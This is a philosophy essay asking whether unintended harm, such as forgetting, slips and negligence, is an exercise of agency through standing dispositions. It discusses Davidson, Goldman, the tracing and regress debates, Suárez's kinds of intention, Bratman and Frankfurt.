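# Can Unintended Harm Be an Exercise of Agency Through Standing Dispositions?

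## The question and the cases that raise it

In the philosophy of action, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. *Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also describes a much wider use of the word, in which anything that brings about a change in something else counts as an agent. Most philosophers use it more narrowly, for intentional action. Much human conduct falls awkwardly between these two uses. People forget appointments, drive out of habit and fail to notice that a guest is upset, and others come to harm as a result. Such harm is unintended if the person neither aimed at it nor used it as a means to their aim. They may have foreseen it and gone ahead anyway, or nobody may have foreseen it.

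Philosophers disagree about whether unintended harm is something a person does or something that merely happens through them. Much of the disagreement concerns standing dispositions, which are people's lasting tendencies to act, notice and respond in certain ways. When a careless driver hits a cyclist, for example, the collision comes from the driver's lasting tendency to be careless, even though the driver did not intend to hit anyone.

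### Four cases

The burglar case comes from Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose essays from 1963 onwards shaped the modern debate. Someone flips a switch to light a room, and the light alerts a burglar in the house. Nobody gets hurt in Davidson's version, but suppose the burglar runs and breaks an ankle on the back steps. The person at the switch neither intended nor foresaw that harm. *Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Davidson sees one event here with several descriptions. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, used the term "accordion effect" for the way an action can be stretched to include its results. For example, whoever turned on the light that alerted the burglar also alerted the burglar.

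In George Sher's hot-car case, from his book *Who Knew?* (2009), the harm comes from an omission. Alessandra drives to her children's school with the family's border collie in the back of the van. The day is very hot, but she leaves the dog there because the pick-up has never taken long. A dispute about misbehaviour and a badly judged punishment keeps her at the school for several hours, and she returns to find the dog unconscious from the heat. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that Alessandra bears the dog no ill will, that she could not have predicted the delay, and that leaving a dog for a couple of minutes does not seem wrong. She intends to leave it in the van, but not for hours. Her failure to let it out is an unwitting omission because she has no idea that she is failing to do anything.

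In Angela Smith's birthday case, someone forgets to send a card or call on a close friend's birthday and realises only afterwards. She never decided to ignore the day. In *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, Bernecker compares forgetting a partner's birthday with a version of Sher's story in which a baby is left in the car. He points out that the baby is harmed by the heatstroke that follows from the forgetting, while the partner is hurt by the forgetting itself, because people expect to be remembered by those who care about them.

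The ranking case has no individual wrongdoer. A company runs a content-ranking system, software that orders the posts on each user's screen. Its engineers built it to increase clicks, and it adjusts the order according to what people have clicked on before. Upsetting posts attract clicks, so over some months certain users see more and more of them and become distressed. Nobody at the company wanted or foresaw this, and nothing in the system represents distress. It is hard to say who, if anyone, did the harm. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, says it remains an open question whether robots and social institutions are genuine agents.

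### Did the agent do it, is it the agent's, and is the agent to blame?

People usually discuss cases like these by asking whether the agent is "responsible". A review of Sher's book *Who Knew?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the word dangerously ambiguous. The reviewer's example is another of Sher's characters, Joliet, who panics at noises downstairs and shoots her own son, believing he is a burglar. Someone who asks whether Joliet is responsible may be asking whether she differs from a cleverly disguised automaton, whether it was she and not her husband who fired, how the shooting should affect our view of her as a loving mother, or whether she belongs in prison. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

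Whether the agent did it is a question about action, as opposed to mere happenings such as being knocked over by a gust of wind or having a nosebleed. Getting up again is something you do, and Ferrero observes that it makes sense to look for a point or apply standards of success only with things that are done. Omissions fit this contrast badly. Jennifer Hornsby, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (1998), notes that when Jane intentionally does not answer a question, no event is Jane's not answering. The same is true of Alessandra's not opening the van, which raises a further difficulty because nothing about it was intentional.

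Something is attributable to an agent when it belongs to the agent as a basis for assessing that agent. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, explains that a person's height does not qualify because it would make no sense to ask people to justify how tall they are. She holds that only what reflects a person's evaluative judgements is open to moral appraisal. David Shoemaker, whom she is arguing against, allows more. A mother may be unable to stop caring about a son who has become a serial killer, and may have no reasons to offer for it, yet her caring shows who she is. On either account, something can be attributable to a person who never chose it. Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, gives the example of anger, which can persist when a person is trying hard not to be angry, and concludes that we are ethically accountable for more than our voluntary acts and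 omissions.

Blame requires more than answerability. Smith explicitly says that a person is open to criticism only if what they are answerable for also violates a moral norm. The traditional view also requires that the agent had enough control over what happened and was aware of what they were doing. Alessandra clearly fails the awareness condition, at least if it requires actual awareness, yet most readers of her story are inclined to blame her.

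The three questions can get different answers in a single case. The person at the switch did alert the burglar, but nobody would blame them for it. Conversely, as Hornsby points out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can be legally liable for an effect, through negligence or strict liability, even when nothing they did or failed to do was intentional. So a finding of liability does not show that the person exercised agency in the narrow sense.

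Philosophers disagree about how the questions bear on one another. Gary Watson held that there are two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability, and that neither reduces to the other. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, places Smith among those who accept attributability alone. Smith replies that her account concerns what people must answer for and was never confined to grading their virtues and vices. Philosophers also disagree about whether what is attributable to a person is also something the person did. In a 2005 article, Smith described evaluative judgement as a kind of activity that involves no choice. Schmitt (2011), in *Mental Agency and Attributionist (or "Real Self") Accounts of Moral Responsibility*, doubts that there is any such middle category between choosing and undergoing. Without it, Schmitt argues, philosophers who share Smith's view must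 either tacitly rely on choice or hold people responsible for things in which they are passive. If that is right, someone could accept that the forgotten birthday is attributable to the forgetful friend and still deny that forgetting it was anything she did.

### Standing dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. It has a trigger and a manifestation. For example, a fragile glass breaks when struck. Other things can block the manifestation. A glass packed in foam survives the blow but is still fragile, and a glass may be fragile for a century without ever breaking. Tiredness, noise and more pressing worries are common obstacles to human dispositions. Capacities also persist when they are not exercised. Ferrero remarks that people who are temporarily unconscious still have the capacity for agency but are not exercising it.

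Several kinds of disposition matter here. A policy is a general intention for a type of occasion, such as never driving after a drink. Michael Bratman, the main theorist of planning in this field, gives a special place to policies about which of one's desires to treat as reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that these policies have the "authority to speak for the agent". A habit forms through repetition, without any such intention, and then runs without thought, as when someone drives the usual route to work on a day off.

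Competences are abilities a person can normally rely on. The ones relevant to forgetting are mental, and *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reproduces the philosopher Randolph Clarke's list of them. People exercise some of them by acting, for instance by turning their attention to a matter. Others, such as remembering, noticing features of a situation, and thinking of a task at the right moment, are not exercised by any intentional act. In Clarke's example of a lapse, a house burns down because someone forgot to turn off a stove.

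Evaluative attitudes, such as care, contempt and indifference, are ways of taking things to matter or not to matter. Smith holds that they govern much of what a person notices as well as what a person chooses, so she thinks many unintentional omissions reflect them. Character traits, such as carelessness or timidity, are broader and may not be a separate kind. Smith argues that a person's selfishness consists only of the particular attitudes that justify calling them selfish.

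Harm can come about through a disposition in two ways. Joliet fired because the noises triggered her tendency to panic. In Alessandra's case, the harm came about because her ability to remember her dog did not manifest itself when it should have. Yet Sher attributes even her lapse to dispositions that were operating at the time. He writes that she would not have forgotten had she been less solicitous of her children, or less anxious in a conflict. Bernecker finds this strained where the owner adores her dog and has never lapsed before, and objects to faulting her character just to have something to blame. But Sher's condition, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets it out, requires that the failure to notice fall below some applicable standard and result from attitudes, dispositions and traits that help to make the person who she is. These need not be bad traits, and devotion to one's children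 could be one of them. Sher therefore still needs to explain which dispositions are the agent's own, as does every view in this area.

### Aristotle's careless man

The oldest statement of the problem is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, book III, chapter 5, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle supports his claim that vice is as much up to us as virtue by appealing to what lawgivers do. They punish people for acts done in ignorance if those people are responsible for their ignorance. They double the penalty for a drunken offender, since he could have stayed sober. They also punish people who are ignorant through carelessness, since they could have taken care. Aristotle then considers the objection that a careless man may just be the sort of person who does not take care.

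Aristotle replies that the man made himself careless. People become careless by living slackly, as they become unjust by cheating and as athletes become fit for a contest by training. Aristotle thinks only a thoroughly senseless person could fail to know that repeated acts produce a matching character. So a man who knowingly lives in a way that makes people careless is careless voluntarily, and he is answerable for what his carelessness leads to. This does not mean he can now stop at will. Someone who has thrown a stone cannot bring it back, although throwing it was up to him.

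The obvious doubt is about those early acts. Much of a person's character forms in childhood, and Aristotle says in book II that the habits we acquire from youth make all the difference. A child whom nobody teaches to check things doesn't know that his character is taking shape. Suppose the slackness began in adult life instead. If the man was slack because he was already careless, we still have to explain how he became careless. If he was not yet careless, he is answerable for a serious harm today because of a few trivial lapses long ago. Aristotle concedes part of this later in the chapter, when he says that we are masters of our actions from beginning to end, but of our states of character only at the beginning.

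Philosophers now call this way of arguing "tracing". It works well enough for some kinds of forgetting. Bernecker compares a man who forgets his partner's birthday for the first time with one who has often forgotten it. The second man is more to blame, because he could have known what his memory was like and set a reminder. In other cases tracing can lead to an endless regress, as Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the regress with John, who presses what he takes to be a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance excuses him unless he is to blame for it, perhaps because he threw away the instruction booklet unread. But he is to blame for throwing it away only if he knew what he was risking, or was to blame for not knowing that, and so on. Unless the chain ends in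 a wrong that John committed knowingly, he is not to blame for Mary's broken arm.

Sher designed the hot-car case to contain no such earlier wrong. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reply that such cases usually do contain one, a failure to take some precaution against forgetting. Perhaps Alessandra should have set an alarm on her phone. Bernecker, writing about the case of the baby, answers that this would be a reason to blame the mother for relying on her memory, not for forgetting. His distinction also bears on Aristotle's careless man. Even if the man made himself careless years ago, it remains an open question whether he is doing anything now, when his carelessness injures someone.

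### The main answers

On the view Davidson made standard, agency requires an actual intention, so a harm is something a person did only if the event was intentional under some description. Other philosophers accept a tacit intention, which shapes conduct without being in mind at the time, or even a hypothetical one, which the person would have had if they had considered the matter. On a competence view, the harm is the agent's when it results from the failure of an ability the agent could normally rely on. Others focus on attitudes and hold that the harm is the agent's when it expresses what the agent cares about or doesn't care about enough.

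## The view that agency needs an actual intention

Much of the later discussion draws on an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man is pumping poisoned water into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, refilling the tank and poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe held that these are four descriptions of one action. She also held that an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it in a certain sense. The question does not apply if the man can honestly answer that he didn't know he was doing it. So if he doesn't know that the water is poisoned, he is pumping intentionally but poisoning the household unintentionally, even though he does both with the same arm movements.

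Davidson turned this idea into a test of agency in his essay "Agency" (1971). A person is the agent of an event if and only if there is some description of what they did under which they did it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view the standard conception of action. The view's central claim is that intentional action is more basic than action, so whatever people do unintentionally depends on something they do intentionally. It also holds that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. Davidson also held that an action is intentional when suitable beliefs and desires cause it in the right way, but someone can accept his test of agency and reject this causal theory.

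### One event under several descriptions

Davidson distinguishes three ways of spilling coffee. A person may spill it intentionally. A person who tips out a cup in the belief that it holds tea spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still their action, because they emptied the cup on purpose. If somebody else jogs their arm, the person holding the cup is not the agent, although it is still correct English to say that this person spilled the coffee.

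The test relies on a difference between intention and agency. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another, but it is the person's action however we describe it. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras. He does not intentionally kill Polonius, but he does kill him, because Polonius is the man behind the arras.

The burglar case works in the same way. The person moves a finger, which flips the switch, turns on the light and alerts the burglar. Davidson thinks the finger movement is the only action here, and that "flipping the switch" and "alerting the burglar" both describe it by its effects. The movement was intentional under the description "turning on the light", so it was an action, and it is still an action when we describe it by an effect that the person never thought of. Davidson treats Feinberg's accordion effect as a mark of agency because it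 applies only to agents. If a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, but not that the bat did.

It is less clear that the person at the switch broke the burglar's ankle, because the burglar chose to run. Davidson admits in a footnote that if Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones has not shot Clifford, and we may or may not want to say that Jones killed him. A similar doubt applies to the broken ankle, but it would disappear if the sudden light had made the burglar fall.

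Even with that reservation, the test counts much unintended harm as the agent's own doing. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button to call for a cup of tea and instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, but if a wave had thrown him against the button with the same consequences, he would not have been the agent. Similarly, a careless driver who hits a cyclist is steering intentionally, and the steering causes the collision, so hitting the cyclist is something the driver does, whether or not the driver foresaw it. The driver's carelessness makes no difference to this conclusion, because a careful driver who hit a cyclist through the same movements of the wheel would be the agent to the same degree.

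### Goldman's separate acts

Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), counts actions differently. He defines an act as a particular person's having a particular property at a particular time. Flipping a switch and alerting a burglar are different properties, so they are different acts, even when a person does both by moving a finger once. In the burglar case, the person moves a finger, flips the switch, turns on the light and alerts the burglar, and each of these acts generates the next.

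Generation is the relation we express with the word "by". The person alerts the burglar by turning on the light, and turns on the light by flipping the switch. The relation holds in only one direction, since the person doesn't flip the switch by alerting the burglar. Goldman takes this as evidence that the acts are distinct, because nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself. Generation is causal in the burglar case, but it can also depend on a convention, as when a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window.

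Suppose a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. On Davidson's way of counting actions, the killing is the movement of her hand, so, oddly, it is over while the king is still alive. Davidson accepts this because she has nothing left to do once she has poured the poison. A philosopher who treats the killing and the pouring as separate actions can avoid this conclusion. Others identify the action with the whole process or with an inner event of trying. According to *Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has proved difficult to argue for any of these choices without begging the question.

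The dispute makes little difference to which harms are the agent's doing. Goldman counts something as an action if it is an intentional action or is generated by one, so alerting the burglar is an unintentional action on his account, as it is on Davidson's. Only Goldman treats the alerting as a separate act, but on both accounts it is an action only if the person did something intentionally.

### Slips, lapses and omissions

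Davidson's test counts many slips as actions. Herstein (2019), in *Nobody's Perfect*, describes a kind of negligence in which someone tries to do one thing and ends up doing another, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake or confusing the coins when giving exact change. Both pass the test because the driver meant to move a foot and the customer meant to hand over coins. Davidson himself discusses misreading a sign and miscalculating a sum. Nobody can really miscalculate on purpose, but someone who miscalculates is still calculating, and intends to get the sum right.

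A harder example of Herstein's is a glass that slips out of someone's hand. Davidson distinguishes tripping from tripping oneself. If I catch my foot on the rug as I walk into the dining room, my walking causes me to trip. Causing the trip is an action of mine, but the trip itself is not. By the same reasoning, someone who reaches for a glass may cause it to fall, but losing their grip on it is not an action.

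The test needs an event that is intentional under some description, and when someone forgets to do something, there is often no event to test. When someone forgets to call a friend on her birthday, there is no event of not calling, just as there was no event of Jane's not answering in Hornsby's example. Davidson also thought that an agent must know what they are doing under some description, and the person who forgets does not know that they are failing to call. Herstein observes that negligence can therefore look like something that happens to us, apart from our agency or even in spite of it, although he argues that this appearance is wrong.

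Some critics think Davidson's test is too narrow even for bodily actions. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman argue in *Agents and Their Actions* that some human actions are not intentional under any description. Movements made out of habit might be examples. Their view still excludes omissions, because they hold that failing to do something is not an action, even when the failure is intentional.

A defender of the test might reply that people who forget things are always doing something else intentionally. Alessandra, for example, was arguing about a punishment while her dog overheated. Perhaps her failure to let the dog out was simply her arguing, described in terms of what she didn't do.

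Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, rejects this kind of identification. In his example, he promises his wife that he will buy milk on the way home, starts thinking about a paper he is writing on omissions, and drives past the shop. He was intentionally driving and was thinking about his work, but he holds that his omission was neither the driving nor the thinking. It was a failure to do what he had meant to do. The case supports him, since he would also have failed to buy milk if he had been listening to the radio instead. Nor was the lack of milk at breakfast an effect of his driving, as the light was an effect of the finger movement, because breakfast would still have lacked milk if he had forgotten his promise and stayed at the office. The accordion stretches only from an action to its effects, so it does not connect his driving to this harm.

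The reply works better for the hot car case. Alessandra intentionally left the dog in the van, which led to its collapse. On Davidson's test, she is the agent of something that harmed the dog, just as the person at the switch is the agent of something that alerted the burglar. But on this account, her action was to park the van and walk into the school when she expected to be back within minutes. People blame her for not coming back, and that is still not something she did. In the milk and birthday cases, there isn't even an earlier act that caused the harm.

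### Tracing blame to an earlier knowing fault

Someone who thinks agency needs an actual intention can accept this result and explain blame by tracing it to something earlier, as Aristotle did with the careless man. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, gives the example of Gus, who punches an old woman on the subway because he can't control himself. If Gus is a blocked novelist who deliberately took a drug to experience his dark side, he is to blame for the punch. If somebody drugged him against his will, he may have an excuse. Gus is in the same state on the subway in both versions, so the difference must come from what happened before.

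Rosen treats ignorance similarly. In his example, Ed goes for a walk in the woods and strays onto private land without realising it. He is culpable for not knowing, and so for trespassing, if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he was watching for signs and still missed them. It makes no difference that he could have checked the property records at the municipal office. Nor does it matter if, unknown to Ed, there is a map of the boundaries in his backpack. He could easily have looked at it, but he had no reason to think it was there, so he did nothing wrong by not looking.

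Herstein lists Matt King's *The Problem with Negligence* (2009) among the works that doubt or reject responsibility for negligent conduct. King raises the same difficulty by pointing out that a negligent person lacks conscious control over the harm, whereas we ordinarily think that responsibility for something requires at least some conscious control over it. A reckless driver knows about the risk and can decide whether to keep taking it, but a driver who has never thought of the risk has no such decision to make. Tracing would answer King's doubt if it led back to a time when the driver knowingly made the wrong decision.

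### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that there is usually no such time. A case from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which Clarke discusses, makes the argument easier to follow. A workman mending a roof in a busy town throws slates down into the street without looking first. Suppose that it simply does not occur to him that someone might be below, and that the slates injure a passer-by. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, has four premises:

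1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. The workman did not know that he was endangering anyone, so we have to ask whether he is to blame for not knowing.
2. A person is to blame for ignorance only if it came from an earlier act or omission for which they are to blame. This is because people cannot decide at will what to believe. Holly Smith calls the earlier failing a "benighting act". The workman's was his failure to look.
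3. A person is directly to blame for something, including a benighting act, only if they were aware at the time that it was wrong, all things considered. This belief must be consciously in their mind. The workman was not aware that he was wrongly failing to look, so we have to find a still earlier failing that explains this further ignorance.
4. The same conditions apply to ignorance of right and wrong as to ignorance of facts.

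The search ends only when it reaches an akratic action, which Elizabeth Harman defines in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate* (2011) as one "done in the belief that one should act differently". The workman is to blame for the injury only if such an act lies behind his ignorance. He might, for example, have skipped a safety course, knowing that he ought to attend and that he might miss something important.

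Zimmerman calls his conclusion the origination thesis and describes it as "pretty radical". Robichaud (2025), in a review of Zimmerman's 2022 book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, explains that most ignorance probably does not begin in knowing wrongdoing. If so, many everyday judgements of blame are mistaken. Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever tell whether someone acted akratically, and so are hardly ever justified in blaming them.

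The premise about moral ignorance makes the argument apply to people's settled outlooks as well as to their lapses. Rosen describes an American father of about 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not for his daughters'. The father takes it for granted that only sons are entitled to this, as does everyone whose opinion he respects. Rosen thinks that the father wrongs his daughters but that it is unreasonable to blame him for it. In another example, Bonnie takes a taxi from a parent who has been waiting in the rain with two children. She knows she has no right to it, but she doesn't much care. Rosen suggests that she doesn't know how much other people's interests matter, and that she may not be at fault for this ignorance either. He calls the suggestion "highly tendentious". It would make indifference a possible excuse, whereas philosophers who base blame on attitudes regard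 indifference as a reason to blame someone.

Much of the debate is about whether the person must be consciously thinking that the act is wrong. Zimmerman argues that nobody can set out to follow or defy a belief they are not thinking about, so such a belief plays no part in their reason for acting. Rik Peels and others reply that it can play a part. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone goes to the park because they need a break from work, and also believes, without thinking about it, that the park is pleasant and that their friends often go there. These beliefs may well be among their reasons for going. If beliefs like these count as awareness, far more wrongdoing is knowing wrongdoing, and tracing will succeed more often. But the workman has no such belief, because the risk never occurred to him.

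Zimmerman supports the awareness requirement with the case of Sam, who walks past a department store without knowing that its next customer will be its millionth and will win a prize. Sam could easily have gone in. It would be unfair of his wife to berate him for not winning, and Zimmerman thinks this is because Sam lacked the kind of control that requires awareness. Clarke's simpler explanation is that Sam's ignorance was not faulty. In Clarke's variation on the case, Sam has read in that morning's paper that a dummy in the shop window will raise its hand when the millionth customer is due. He passes the window while the hand is up and fails to make the connection. His wife now has some reason to complain, although Sam is no more aware of his chance to win than before. Zimmerman's requirement does not explain why the two cases seem different.

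Rosen gives a different reason for his view. He says we cannot reasonably expect people to refrain from something if they blamelessly think they have a right to do it. Clarke replies that this depends on what "expect" means. If it means "predict", the claim is true but has no bearing on blame. If it means "regard as obligated", the claim is false, because people still have obligations that they are blamelessly mistaken about. If it means "regard as blameworthy for failing", Rosen has only restated his conclusion.

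### The hot car and the trouble with tracing

In the hot-car case, there is no obvious point at which Alessandra knowingly did wrong. When she left the dog in the van, she believed she would be back within minutes. She did not set an alarm, but she had no idea she would need one. During the dispute she did not ask herself whether she was forgetting anything, and she was unaware of this omission too. If any of these omissions was wrong, she did not know it, so by the regress argument she is to blame only if she committed some earlier fault, and Sher's story contains none. A follower of Zimmerman must therefore say that Alessandra is not to blame for what happened to the dog.

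Nelkin and Rickless think such cases usually involve a neglected precaution, and they relax the requirement. They hold that a person can be to blame for a lapse if they were aware of doing something that risked making them forget, even if they never decided to take that risk against their better judgement. Alessandra would meet this condition if she had realised, on her way into the school, that she might lose track of time, but nothing in the story suggests that she did.

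Clarke describes a case, modelled on Sher's, in which none of the earlier conduct seems wrong. Bob parks outside his daughter's school at a quarter to three, in a space where parking is prohibited from three o'clock so that buses can get past. Picking her up has never taken more than a couple of minutes. This time an administrator mistakenly insists that she has misbehaved badly, and it takes half an hour to sort out. Bob knows where he parked and when the buses need the space, and he may notice that he has been talking for twenty minutes, but he doesn't put these facts together. He could have set a timer before leaving the car, but doing that every day would be obsessive. Clarke judges that Bob is to blame for not moving the car, though he may not be to blame for being unaware that he had to. If Clarke is right, the regress argument fails at its first step, because people can be to blame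 for what they do in ignorance without being to blame for the ignorance.

Clarke's argument depends on readers sharing his judgement about Bob, and he grants that his verdicts on such cases are open to dispute. He also argues that when a few principles imply that so many ordinary judgements are wrong, we have reason to suspect the principles. Zimmerman could answer that people are angry about the delayed buses and are looking for somebody to blame. But neither verdict on Bob helps to explain his lapse on the view that agency needs an actual intention. If Bob is blameless, his lapse does not trace back to an earlier fault. If he is to blame, it is for the omission itself, which does not count as an action on Davidson's test.

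Manuel Vargas raised a further objection in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). Even when tracing leads to an earlier choice, the person may have been unable to foresee the harm. His example is Jeff, an unhappy teenager who notices that unpleasant boys are popular with girls and deliberately becomes like them. Years later, as a manager, he has to lay off some employees and is rude and inconsiderate about it, which by then comes naturally to him. His character comes from a choice he made at school, but at that age he could hardly have foreseen how he would treat employees at a company he had never heard of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Vargas and Zimmerman among those who think that the agent must have had in mind the specific kind of result that occurred.

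John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini (2009) reply that more general foresight is enough. The teenage Jeff could have foreseen that becoming unpleasant would lead him to treat some people badly, and the layoffs are an instance of that. This is a good answer about Jeff, who wanted to become the kind of person who treats others badly, but it is less convincing about ordinary forgetfulness. Everyone who relies on their memory knows that it will someday fail and that somebody may suffer as a result. If such general knowledge were enough, tracing would make people responsible for almost every lapse. It would still not show that Alessandra was at fault, because she did nothing wrong in trusting her memory on an ordinary trip to the school.

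## Tacit and hypothetical intentions

If agency requires an actual intention, then forgetting a friend's birthday is not something a person does, and neither is failing to go back to a hot van. Some philosophers still tie agency to intention, but more loosely. For them, it can be enough that a person formed an intention earlier and stopped thinking about it, or does one thing in the course of carrying out an intention to do another. On still looser views, a person with no relevant intention can exercise agency if they are ready to step in when something goes wrong, or if they would have formed the intention had they thought about the matter. Loosening the link counts more of a person's conduct as their own, but makes this depend less on what was in their mind at the time.

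### Suárez's four intentions

Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that people always act for the sake of a single ultimate end. An obvious objection is that they hardly ever think about this end. Aquinas replied that travellers don't need to think about their destination at every step. They decided where to go before they set out, and the force of that decision keeps them walking while they think about other things.

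Later theologians built a classification on this idea. The best-known version comes from Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit who lectured in Rome in the 1580s. Penner (2018), in *Four Kinds of Intention*, reconstructs Suárez's conditions, and the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Intention* gives short definitions that largely agree with them:

- A person has an actual intention of reaching an end if they are thinking of the end as they act and intend to reach it.
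- They have a virtual intention if they formed the intention earlier, have stopped thinking of the end, have not changed their mind, and are acting as they are because of the earlier intention.
- They have a merely habitual intention if they formed it earlier and have never given it up, but it has no effect on what they are doing now.
- They have an interpretative intention if they never formed the intention but would have formed it if they had thought about the matter.

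Charles Coppens illustrated all four kinds of intention with a story in an 1895 textbook. A father sends his son to help a family in distress. The boy sets out with an actual intention to help, which becomes virtual as he walks along thinking about other things. He then spends hours at a friend's house, where the errand has no influence on him and his intention is merely habitual. When he arrives, the family is so poor that he gives them more than his father told him to, because he is sure his father would have wanted this. The interpretative intention belongs to the father, who knows nothing about it.

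Virtual intentions fit easily into Davidson's account. A walker who is lost in thought and treads on a neighbour's seedlings is still intentionally walking to the station, so trampling the seedlings is something the walker does, though not intentionally. It is harder to say what remains of an intention once the person stops thinking about it. Suárez's example is a priest who means to celebrate Mass and becomes distracted halfway through. Suárez suggests that the force of the intention remains in whatever power carries out the priest's movements, and that each movement prompts the next. This suggestion can't explain a doctor who plans to make a medicine for his patients and goes out the next morning to gather herbs for it without thinking of them, because nothing could have kept his movements going while he slept. Suárez is sure that such cases occur, and elsewhere he suggests that memory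 plays a part in virtual intention.

Suárez finds habitual intentions much less useful. Some theologians held that a devout person who commits a minor sin still acts habitually for the sake of God. Suárez answers that the devotion has no influence on the sin, so it would be better to say that the person has a lasting relation to God while sinning. Penner sees a more limited role for habitual intentions in assessing the person rather than the act, since it matters to that assessment that someone is disposed to form good intentions, even when the disposition has no effect on what they do.

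Suárez never settled on one account of interpretative intention, and Penner finds three in his works. In a book on the sacraments, Suárez considers a drunk priest who says the words of consecration over some bread, and mentions the view that someone who voluntarily gets drunk has an interpretative intention of doing whatever they then do. This view resembles tracing, and Penner doubts that interpretative intention adds anything to it.

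In a second work, interpretative intention depends on what the person's actual end leads to by its nature, so someone who acts justly without thinking of God still acts for God's sake. Most later textbooks adopted the third account, which depends on what the person would have intended. An atheist who acts justly acts for God's sake on the second account but not on the third, because thinking about God would not lead the atheist to dedicate the action to God.

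### Policies and motivational potential

Bratman's policies resemble virtual intentions, in that a person settles on a policy once and can then act on it many times with little thought. Suppose that a doctor has a policy of not answering her phone at dinner. It rings one evening while she is telling a story, and she lets it ring without considering whether to pick it up. The caller is a neighbour whose child has collapsed. The doctor had decided to ignore calls of this kind, though she never made a decision about this one. When a person acts or refrains from acting because of a policy, the act or omission is tacitly intended, even if the policy does not cross their mind. This covers some omissions that Davidson's test excludes, because a policy can be a policy of not doing something. Tacitly intending to ignore the call does not mean that the doctor intended the harm to the child.

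In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) loosens the link in another way, by arguing against what he calls the Simple View, that people do something intentionally only if they intend to do it. Bratman thinks of intentions as parts of plans, which help people coordinate what they do over time and with one another. A plan can't help with this if the person believes they can't carry it out, so it is normally irrational to have intentions that could not all succeed if one's beliefs were true. Desires don't have to meet this requirement, so someone can want to play basketball and finish a paper today, while knowing there isn't time for both, without being irrational.

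Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game the player tries to guide a missile into a target. Both games are difficult, and the player knows that the machines will shut down if both missiles are about to hit. There is a reward for hitting either target, so it makes sense to try for both. Suppose the player hits the first target through skill. This looks intentional, so on the Simple View the player must have intended to hit it. But the player was trying just as hard to hit the second target, and so must have intended to hit that too. The player knows that these two intentions can't both succeed, so it would be irrational to have them both. Since playing this way is not irrational, Bratman concludes that the player hit the first target intentionally without intending to hit it.

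On Bratman's own view, acting intentionally requires an intention to do something, but not necessarily that very thing. The action may lie in the "motivational potential" of a different intention. Speaks (2004) explains in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* that an action lies in an intention's motivational potential if the person could do it in the course of carrying out that intention. For example, a marathon runner intends to run the race and knows that this will wear down her sneakers. She works out how to get through the race, but not how to wear down her sneakers. Even so, it is plausible that she wears them down intentionally.

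The same reasoning applies to foreseen harm. Suppose someone uses a leaf blower at six in the morning, knowing it will wake the baby next door. Waking the baby is neither their end nor a means to it, so the harm is unintended. On Bratman's view, they may still wake the baby intentionally. He considers this an advantage, because our interest in holding people responsible can then affect which actions we call intentional without distorting how we describe what people intend.

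Speaks points out that an action can lie in the motivational potential of an intention without being intentional. People carrying out an intention do many small things that they don't do intentionally, such as shifting their weight from one foot to the other, so a further condition has to rule these out. That condition may well be some kind of awareness, since the runner knows about her sneakers and the person with the leaf blower knows about the baby. If it is, Bratman's view covers foreseen harm but not harm that the person never thought of.

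### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt, in "The Problem of Action" (1978), gave up the requirement of a prior intention. Causal theories such as Davidson's distinguish actions from mere movements by what caused them. Frankfurt thought we should look instead at how a person is related to their movements while they are happening. His example is a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction and may never touch the controls. The driver is still guiding the car because, in Frankfurt's words, "he was prepared to intervene if necessary", and he was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

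A movement is something a person does if and only if the person is in a position to correct it and would do so if it started to go wrong. The correction has to come from the person. When pupils widen as the light fades, for example, the adjustment serves a purpose, but the person does not make it.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that Frankfurt's idea of guidance captures something that causal theories leave out. In one of Davidson's own examples, a climber is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber had a desire and a belief that would make sense of letting go, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Di Nucci's explanation is that the climber had lost control. Di Nucci also considers it essential that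 guidance is a passive kind of control. If controlling a movement were a further action, the account would explain action in terms of action, which would be circular.

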